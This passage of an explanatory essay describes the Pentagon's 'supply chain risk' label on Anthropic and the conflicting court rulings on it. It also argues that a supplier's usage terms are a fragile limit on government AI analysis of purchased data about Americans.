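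The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of California found that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Eastman, a commentator sympathetic to the Pentagon, says the court accepted that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential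 operations (2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settled whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. The department reasonably argues that elected officials and courts, not a company, should decide what the military may do. But Congress and the courts have decided very little about purchased data, so for now a supplier's terms may be one of the few outside limits on its use. These terms are a fragile protection because the people in the records have no say in the contract, as with LinkedIn's ban on scraping, and the government can look for a supplier with looser terms or run a downloadable model itself.
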